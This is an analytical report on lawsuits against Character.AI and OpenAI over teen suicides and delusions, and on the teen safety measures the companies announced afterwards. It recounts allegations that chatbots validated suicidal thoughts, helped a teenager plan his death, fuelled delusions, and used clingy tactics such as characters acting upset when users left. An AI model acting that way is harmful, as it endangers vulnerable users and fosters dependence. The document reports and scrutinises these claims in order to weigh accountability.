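# Meetali Jain on the teen safety measures AI companies announced after being sued

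## The lawsuits and the announcements that followed them

Meetali Jain is a lawyer and the founder and executive director of Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation called Tech Justice Law Project until 2026. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), she filed the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies. She estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about suicide, self-harm, dependency or delusions that they attribute to chatbots. Most of her cases concern Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant.

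After the first suits, both companies announced protections for teenagers. Character.AI built a separate model for teens and later ended open-ended chat (free conversation with a chatbot character) for users under 18. OpenAI introduced parental controls, a system that predicts whether a user is a minor, and a teen version of ChatGPT. These measures began as voluntary, so the companies could change or withdraw them without breaking a law or a court order. The lawsuits may not account for all of these measures. The courts have so far decided less than Tech Justice Law's own statements suggest, and the timing is less clear than it appears.

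### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court that October, for herself and for his estate. The defendants were Character Technologies, the company behind the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. Tech Justice Law filed the case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues technology companies, and Jain served as co-counsel.

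Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Sewell became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

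Garcia's central legal theory was product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for harm caused by defective products, typically physical things such as cars or water heaters. The defect can be in the design or a missing warning. In the strict form of product liability, the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the maker was careless or knew of the problem. This is easier to prove than negligence, which is why much of the dispute is over whether a chatbot is a "product" at all. Character.AI's lawyers said it was a service, which was the prevailing view of software (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

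Garcia added claims for negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She argued that Google was liable because it had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute it.

### What the May 2025 ruling decided

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed in an order she signed on 20 May 2025, which the court entered the next day.

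Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but some treat the thing that delivers them differently. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from its design. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The design claims concerned the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms programmed into the characters, and the lack of any way to filter out indecent material. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The company later said it would fix some of the design problems, most clearly the lack of age checks.

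Conway did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. She allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they are at that stage. She also left open whether her court had jurisdiction over the two founders, who could contest it again after 90 days. She dismissed the emotional distress claim because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was not aimed at Garcia.

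In its statement *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Tech Justice Law announced that the First Amendment "does not apply here", that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction. Conway had held none of these things. Some critics thought even her actual ruling went too far. The free-speech group FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed to a limit of any ruling at this stage. Conway inferred from Google employees' concerns about an earlier chatbot that Google may have known of the danger, but she could not consider evidence of how Google then responded to those concerns.

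So Garcia could continue her case. No judge or jury ever found that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and one trial judge's reasoning does not bind other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The second founding case concerned Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. When his parents, Matt and Maria, were considering a lawsuit, a friend put them in touch with Jain because of her work on Garcia, according to the New York Times coverage that Tech Justice Law (2025) reproduces. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. The law firm Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law represent them, and the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* lists Jain and two colleagues as counsel alongside Edelson's lawyers.

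The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that over several months it validated his darkest thoughts and helped him plan his death. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which they say was meant to keep users engaged by constantly validating them. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) adds that the Raines expect to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the model's release. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation, typical of a design claim, that OpenAI already had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

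Their claims resemble Garcia's and include strict product liability for defective design and missing warnings, negligence and wrongful death. Tech Policy Press also lists a claim of deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that OpenAI denies its product was responsible for Adam's death.

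### Filings and announcements side by side

The table pairs legal events with the company announcements that followed them. Where the two are further apart, the companies may well have posted smaller updates in between.

| Filing or ruling | Announcement | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | First new safety features, October 2024 | 0 (press account) |
| Two Texas families sue Character.AI, 9 December 2024 | Teen model, 12 December 2024 | 3 |
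| Garcia ruling, 21 May 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors, 29 October 2025 | 161 |
| Raine sues OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Post on planned safeguards, 26 August 2025 | 0 |
| Three more complaints against Character.AI, 15 and 16 September 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors, 29 October 2025 | 44 and 43 |
| Seven suits against OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | Under-18 principles for its models, 18 December 2025 | 42 |
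| Florida sues OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, 18 August 2026 | 78 |

The dates in the first row are the least certain. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* puts the Garcia filing and the company's changes on the same day, but it gets the year of Sewell's death wrong. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reproduces a company post, dated 23 October 2024, about the features. The date of the Texas suit comes from The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*, which places it on the Monday of the week Character.AI announced the teen model.

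That three-day gap is less damning than it looks, because companies do not build a new model in three days. In Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company says it developed the teen model "in the past month", which puts the work after Garcia's suit and mostly before the Texas one. It also told Futurism, in its reply to the Texas families, that it was already creating a model for teens. Garcia's suit could have prompted the company to build the model. The Texas suit probably did not, though it may have hurried the announcement.

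The October 2025 decision is harder to attribute to any single filing. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, described both litigation and pressure from regulators as background to it. The company's blog post cited news reports and questions from regulators but, Futurism noted, never mentioned the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter, because a company being sued has good reason not to mention it. But the company did face other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the same week as the announcement. Even Tech Justice Law, on an earlier version of its page *Ensuring AI Safety*, lists its original lawsuit alongside state investigations and further cases. These causes also reinforce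 each other, since Tech Justice Law's clients testified before the Senate that September because of what had happened to their families.

The number of lawsuits also makes timing weak evidence that any one of them prompted an announcement. By June 2026, individual suits against OpenAI numbered in the dozens, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, so almost any announcement will closely follow one of them. An announcement can also follow news of a suit that clearly didn't prompt it. Tech Justice Law's list of coverage includes a *Rolling Stone* story about a suit over ChatGPT's medical advice to a pastor, dated the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens.

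In each pair, the lawsuit came before the announcement or on the same day, which is consistent with litigation having pushed the companies to act. Internal documents showing when and why work on each measure began would be much better evidence. Plaintiffs can demand such documents before trial, but Garcia's case ended before a trial could make them public.

### The litigation since November 2025

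On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman over GPT-4o. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from survivors who allege delusions or other psychological harm. The claims include product liability, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Only one of the seven people, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, was a minor. The rest were between 23 and 48, so protections for teenagers would not have covered them. In Tech Justice Law's announcement (2025), Jain said that "the time for OpenAI regulating itself is over".

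Her organisation and its partner filed four of these suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, where the Raines had already sued. California courts can coordinate cases that share questions of fact or law, putting them before one judge even when the plaintiffs filed in different counties. Coordination matters a lot for suits like these because one judge's view on whether ChatGPT is a product could then shape all of them.

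Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, and also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. Character.AI later told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' suits over injuries to minors.

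Nothing public indicates that the settlement obliges Character.AI to keep its limits on minors. In a joint statement with the Social Media Victims Law Center, the company promised to "continue to champion" teen safety, a promise that would be hard to enforce. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Conway's ruling.

State governments have since taken up similar arguments. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), written by two defence-side lawyers, describes the suit as the first state action over an AI chatbot. Kentucky is suing under consumer-protection and privacy law, and seeks civil penalties, the company's profits and a permanent injunction. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) argues in the complaint that the October 2025 change was "not a complete ban", because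 minors kept access to other features.

Florida followed with a suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) presents it as the first state suit against the company. The Next Web counts ten claims, two of them for product liability. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT lacks tools for parental oversight, which is odd because OpenAI had introduced parental controls the year before. When more states opened an investigation later that month, OpenAI told the Miami Herald that ChatGPT now gives minors "a more protective experience".

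More claims followed within ten weeks of the announcement of ChatGPT for Teens. On 14 October 2026 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. Two days later, according to the current version of its page *Ensuring AI Safety*, Tech Justice Law announced several new suits of its own, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A release dated 26 October concerns a husband who alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions and her attempt to murder him. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* had pointed out a year earlier, about Character.AI, that a new safeguard does not cancel a claim over an earlier injury.

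## Character.AI's teen model and its end to open-ended chat for minors

In December 2024, Character.AI restricted what its characters would say to teenagers. Less than a year later, it decided to end open-ended chat between minors and its characters, and Jain published a detailed response the same day.

### The December 2024 teen model

Character.AI's main change was a second language model for users under 18. Adults stayed on the existing model, and a company spokesperson described the teen model as "more conservative", particularly about romance, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*.

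The company filtered both the teen model's replies and users' messages. Classifiers (programs that label text as acceptable or not) screened the teen model's replies more strictly than replies to adults. Teenagers could also reach only some of the hundreds of millions of user-made characters, according to the company's community guidelines, which the compliance site ConductAtlas reproduces. The company argued that bad replies often come from users trying to provoke them, and it adjusted the tools that filter users' messages. It also said it would end the conversations of users who broke its rules.

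Axios quoted the company as saying that, "in certain cases", a pop-up would direct users to a crisis line if the system detected language about suicide or self-harm. A notice appeared after an hour on the platform. Teenagers had less control over these notices than adults, who could customise them, and the company said teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss them. Every chat already carried a disclaimer that the character was not real, and the company made it more prominent.

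Character.AI also promised parental controls for the first quarter of 2025, and later introduced a "parental insights" tool. Until then, parents had no clear way to find out whether their child used the app. The parents of all three teenagers in the first two lawsuits said they hadn't known.

Adults got the notices and disclaimers too, but the teen model and the stricter settings applied only to users who said they were under 18. The company confirmed to CBS News that users reported their own age, and that it had tools to stop people from trying again after failing the age check. Those tools would stop a 12-year-old from immediately changing the answer to 13, but not a 14-year-old from claiming to be 18 on the first try. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* tested a set of characters and found that access depended on the registered age. Accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could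 not open them, while an account registered to an adult could open every one.

Nobody knows how many minors used the adult model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Kentucky's complaint cited more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which about 2.1 million, or roughly a tenth, had a declared age under 18. Futurism, however, describes the app's users as largely minors. If the true share was even half what Futurism suggests, most of the teenagers on Character.AI were getting the adult version.

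### The October 2025 limits

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered that limit as the date approached.

Character.AI also announced new age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age). An in-house model would estimate the age of every new and existing user from the kinds of characters they chose to talk to and other data from the site or third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, which reposts a report from The Verge. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that the company would combine the model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. If those failed, the company planned to use facial recognition and identity documents. It also said it would set up and fund an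 independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on safety in AI entertainment (MLex (2025) summarises the announcement).

Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. A guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also says that they lost only open-ended chat. Jain's statement therefore overstates the change when it refers to the company's "decision to raise the minimum age to 18 and above". She seems to have known this, because she complained to Bloomberg Law that the company hadn't explained what other entertainment it would offer minors. State attorneys general later objected that the restriction did not cover the Stories feature.

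Character.AI explained its decision to end open-ended chat for minors by citing questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its 2024 teen model had consisted mostly of content controls. The company accepted that better filters might not resolve those questions, though it did not admit that chatting harms teenagers.

Character.AI also said it was going further than its peers. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC he hoped the step "raises the bar for everybody else", eWeek reported. In July 2026 the company told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it would "push others across the industry to adopt similar safety standards".

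This is a fair description of the rule itself. Meta, for example, was then planning to let parents block their children's chats with AI characters, which leaves the decision to each parent (Nolan). In Australia, eSafety examined Character.AI and three smaller companion apps, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Chai put its companions behind a paid subscription and Nomi promised more age checks, both weaker steps than removing chat for minors. Chub AI took a stricter step and withdrew from the country. However, the strictness of a company's rule doesn't show how well the company enforces it.

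### Jain's response

In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction*, Jain welcomed the decision as "a good first step" that Character.AI should have taken before it launched the product to everyone. She saw a familiar pattern in which a technology company launches a product globally, harms young people and then makes "minimal product changes".

She is right that the company could have done this sooner. Closing chat to people who say they are under 18 requires no new technology. Saying that nobody knew at launch how teenagers would take to these characters would be a poor excuse for the year that passed after Garcia sued.

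The word "minimal" is harder to defend, because SiliconANGLE put the affected users at about 10% of the app's 20 million, although Anand said that earlier restrictions had already driven away much of the under-18 audience. Matthew Bergman, whose firm brought the Garcia case with Jain's organisation, was far more positive than Jain. He told Bloomberg Law that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner".

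### Age checks and privacy

Jain objected that the company had not addressed how it would verify users' ages or protect their privacy while doing so. Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency". The first half of Jain's objection was overstated, because the company had named its methods that day. But the company left out details that outsiders would need to judge those methods, such as how often the model misclassifies a teenager as an adult.

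Later events give her more support. The October announcement covered new and existing users, but eSafety says the company introduced age assurance for Australians in early 2026, after the regulator had used its powers to demand information from it. The regulator found that none of the four apps had robust age checks before that.

There is little evidence about how well the checks work. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, calls enforcement weak and says that they still get in, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal and points to the app's large presence on TikTok. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, recounts a test in which a character tried to move a researcher posing as a 12-year-old to a "private" chat. The test has no clear date and may well predate the change. Nobody appears to have published an independent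 test of the new system, which would mean registering as an adult, behaving like a teenager and checking whether the app detects it.

State officials are nevertheless unconvinced. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put itself up for sale, telling users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrived. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were incomplete and not compulsory, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They argued that the restriction works only on users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that a buyer could reverse it. This is one side's account, as they had investigated the company and failed to reach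 an agreement with it. But their point about a buyer holds either way, because the limits were voluntary from the start.

Jain had asked about the data that age checks collect. The bankruptcy also created a much larger privacy problem, because by November 2026 users' chats were for sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stores every exchange on its servers. One bidder offered $10 million for the app, its models, its user accounts and its chats, on condition that the court let the chats be transferred without asking users again (Brinsa). Disney separately bid $20 million for a technology licence that the company says includes no user data.

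Bell (2026) reported in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that officials say the sale would include explicit conversations with children. The company's past reliance on self-reported age also causes a problem here. The attorneys general think the company probably filed a lot of minors' data under adult accounts, so a buyer who agreed to exclude children's chats could not reliably find them.

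The company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts. But according to Bot Mutiny, the policy allows the company to transfer user data.

### Teenagers who lost access

Jain also warned about "the possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access" for young people who had come to depend on the characters. Other supporters of the ban shared this worry. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, said some children might feel as if their best friend had died. She asked California's public health department to warn parents, but the department did not tell KQED whether it would.

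"Suddenly" is debatable, since teenagers had 27 days' notice and a shrinking daily time limit. The company said it had consulted experts and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for children, thought the time limits were better than stopping overnight but wanted a slower withdrawal. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence.

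Some teenagers took the end of open-ended chat badly. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence, an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts about several chatbot apps. One user described losing access, as a minor, to an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Another quit a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, which is the loss of privacy Jain had in mind. Several users favoured limits on sexual content for minors but thought a total ban too broad.

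These posts can't show how common such reactions were. The study used a language model to estimate which posts came from teenagers and did not confirm anyone's age. People who post about losing a chatbot are also probably the ones who minded most. The study did not measure anyone's mental health before and after they lost access.

In 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and negative Reddit posts rose for close to a month, according to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* That case is only roughly comparable to Character.AI's, because Replika users could still talk to their companions. Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, cautions that the evidence does not establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

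Jain's concern was reasonable, but while there is evidence that the cutoff caused distress, there is none that it caused lasting harm. The distress also doesn't clearly count against the ban, because a teenager who cries for days over losing a chatbot may have needed a more gradual cutoff but may also be the kind of user the ban was meant to help.

### The design of the chatbots, and adults

Jain's broadest objection was that the change kept the "underlying design features" that make both adults and children dependent. She told Bloomberg Law that an age limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently".

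This matters less for a teenager whom the company correctly identifies as a minor, because someone who cannot chat with a character avoids most of what makes the chats hard to leave. For everyone else, she has a point. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a user whose character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes new characters emailing users to draw them into more conversations. An age limit of 18 changes neither practice for adults or for minors who pass as adults. The company's own reasoning also supports her, because if open-ended chat may be a problem even with perfect filters, it is not obvious why the problem would stop when a user turns 18.

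The usual answer is that adults may choose their own entertainment. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the company's decision to the age ratings that film and video-game companies adopt voluntarily. On that view, an age limit is appropriate, but redesigning the product for adults would be overreach. The comparison works only if adults can stop using these chatbots as easily as they can stop watching a film.

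Jain thinks many can't. She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 80% of the roughly 250 people who had contacted her organisation by July 2026 were men. She said some were using a chatbot for 10 to 16 hours a day at their worst. One of her clients, Jacob Irwin, was a 31-year-old cybersecurity worker. She says he came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a way to bend time. He repeatedly ended up in psychiatric care against his will.

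These accounts are a good reason to study adults, but they cannot show how common the harm is. People contact a lawyer known for suing chatbot companies because they believe a chatbot hurt them or someone close to them. Satisfied users have no reason to call, and many who were harmed will never have heard of her. The 250 accounts also involve several different products, so there is no single group of users from which to calculate a rate. Nobody has checked in each case whether the chatbot caused the problem or someone already unwell turned to it.

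The 80% figure has the same weakness. Men may be more vulnerable, but they may also use these products more, or recognise themselves more readily in news stories about men with delusions. In its summary of the interview, the Bureau says chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men", which doesn't follow from who contacted one organisation.

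## OpenAI's parental controls, age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI kept open-ended chat available to teenagers and tried to make it safer. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and launched a teen version of ChatGPT that August. Jain commented at each stage, and also when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model her clients blame.

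### Parental controls

OpenAI launched its parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the controls take effect only after the other person accepts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, "extreme beauty ideals" and sexual, romantic or violent role-play on the teenager's account. Only the parent can turn this filter off.

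Parents can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off voice mode, image generation and memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations in later ones. They can keep their child's chats out of OpenAI's training data but cannot read them.

When software flags possible signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the teen's parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI later added alerts for possible eating disorders and for accounts it closes over violence. In its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns.

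All of this depends on a parent and teenager agreeing to link their accounts. A teenager who is hiding a crisis from their parents has a reason to refuse. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, although OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it.

Many parents would not know to send one. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a Senate subcommittee that 7 in 10 teenagers used AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew. Out of 100 teenagers, that would be 70 users, only about 26 of whom had a parent who knew. The figures come from a 2024 report, and more parents may know by now. Parents who know may still not use the controls. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT’s youth safeguards must be robust, easy to set up*, cites a survey in which only about 47% of parents used the parental controls on smartphones. The others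 often skipped them because they found them hard to set up.

Jain wanted a rule that didn't depend on parents or the user's age. She told Olson that ChatGPT should never give instructions for suicide, even to adults, and asked, "Why can't there be bright lines around those outputs?" OpenAI had just said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide at all with users it identified as minors, even in fiction.

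Jain's rule would apply to adults as well as minors, but it would restrict fewer conversations. Adults could still talk about suicidal feelings, or write a novel in which a character dies by suicide, but they wouldn't get instructions. The rule would also protect teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults. Deciding what counts as an instruction is hard, because the same medical fact can protect one person and endanger another. The rule would need a careful definition, but the difficulty of writing one isn't a good reason to limit the rule to minors.

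### Age prediction

OpenAI announced age prediction two weeks before the parental controls, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and began rolling it out on 20 January 2026. Users who say they are under 18 get the teen protections automatically. Age prediction is mainly for finding minors who say they are adults.

The system considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, they can keep using the teen version or prove their age through Persona, the identity-checking service that Character.AI also named. Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona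 deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

OpenAI promised in 2025 that when it was unsure of someone's age, it would "default to the under-18 experience". But the company now says that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some extra content protections but not the full teen set, as Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026). A 13-year-old who registers as an adult could therefore spend two weeks outside the teen version even if the system works as designed.

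Any age prediction system will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to minors and 900 to adults. If the system misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (both rates are invented), 10 minors end up in the adult version and 45 adults in the teen version. The teen version would then hold 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of its users would be adults, even though the system is right about 95% of adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then have to ask more adults for a selfie or an ID.

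OpenAI has not published its real error rates. The Wall Street Journal reported that the age prediction system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Sherwood News. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If both figures are right and the error rate applies to all of these users, roughly 12 million minors would be in the adult version, though OpenAI may have improved the system since.

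It is even less clear how often the system mistakes adults for teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who saw the age check as an invasion of privacy, but such complaints can't show how common the mistake is.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the qualities people liked in it, such as warmth. OpenAI did not mention safety or the lawsuits in the announcement.

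Jain responded the next day in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). She said OpenAI had begun to add "basic safety measures" only after her clients spoke up and sued. She called it "no coincidence" that the announcement came a day before a California judge let 13 lawsuits against the company proceed together. In her view, OpenAI wanted to limit its liability before a likely stock market listing.

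OpenAI launched both parental controls and age prediction after the Raines sued, which fits her first claim. Her further charge, that OpenAI knowingly sacrificed safety to stay ahead of competitors, is still an allegation.

The "no coincidence" claim is weaker. OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, shortly before the Raines sued, but brought it back because some paying customers missed it. So OpenAI had wanted to drop the model before any of Jain's clients sued. Retiring the model doesn't remove its liability for earlier injuries, as Jain pointed out, though it could prevent new injuries.

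OpenAI's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A company facing 13 lawsuits over a model has an obvious reason to retire it. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits, but as with Character.AI, that proves little about whether they influenced the decision. The 0.1% figure may also understate GPT-4o's popularity. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the figure is a share of all users, it counts many who could not have chosen it.

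Jain called the retirement "an important victory" for the families, with the model "finally being pulled from the market". That was premature, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers and let business and education customers use it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Still, the retirement removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT accounts for adults as well as minors, which the teen protections could not do.

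### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes it as a set of instructions, filters, settings and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users who say they are in that age range or whom the age prediction system classifies as minors. It is not a separate app or model.

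In *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". But several of the protections still require a linked parent or a change of settings.

| Protection | Default for a recognised teenager |
|---|---|
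| Filter for sensitive content | On; only a linked parent can turn it off |
| Limits on romantic and human-like language | On |
| Reminders to take breaks and that ChatGPT is an AI | On |
| Study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off until the teenager or parent sets them |
| Quiet hours | Off until a linked parent sets them |
| Alerts to a parent | On, but only for linked accounts |
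| Limits on saved memories | Off in most places; a linked parent can turn memory off |

The limits on human-like language come closest to Jain's concern with design. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot must avoid romantic language, must not hint that it is conscious or has feelings, and must not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally. OpenAI also bars terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). But a chatbot can be very easy to get attached to even if it never claims to have feelings. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can still choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

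The dispute over memory is about the same risk. Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the lack of default protections such as a limit on long-term memory "a major gap in safety" (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). His colleague Josh Golin told Engadget that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them (*How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*).

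Memory has a use too, since a tutor is more helpful if it remembers where a student struggled last week. But tutoring doesn't require remembering what a teenager confides, and OpenAI could leave memory off until a family chooses to turn it on. The current default is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's promise.

Jain said the launch showed that OpenAI was feeling public pressure. She told the company to "move beyond platitudes", explain how it builds its products and how it would carry out its safeguards, and commit to independent testing. As long as AI companies police themselves, she said, "we will never be able to hold them to their word".

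States can sue a company that misrepresents its product's safety, as eight states did that October, so "never" is too strong. But states need evidence that the product falls short of the promises, and the company holds much of it. OpenAI has started publishing its own tests of how its models answer minors on sensitive subjects, but those tests don't cover the age-prediction system or the parental alerts. Torney and Radesky noted that outsiders still did not know how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took or how often the system failed to send one.

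### Outside tests

Several outside tests of OpenAI's measures date from November 2025, before ChatGPT for Teens existed. Zhu, in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, describes a series of tests she ran for the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, using a simulated teen account. She found problems with age checks, delays before restrictions took effect, exposure to risky content and purchases within chats. A simulated account can show that such failures happen but not how often real teenagers encounter them. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that the results do not establish how the current product performs.

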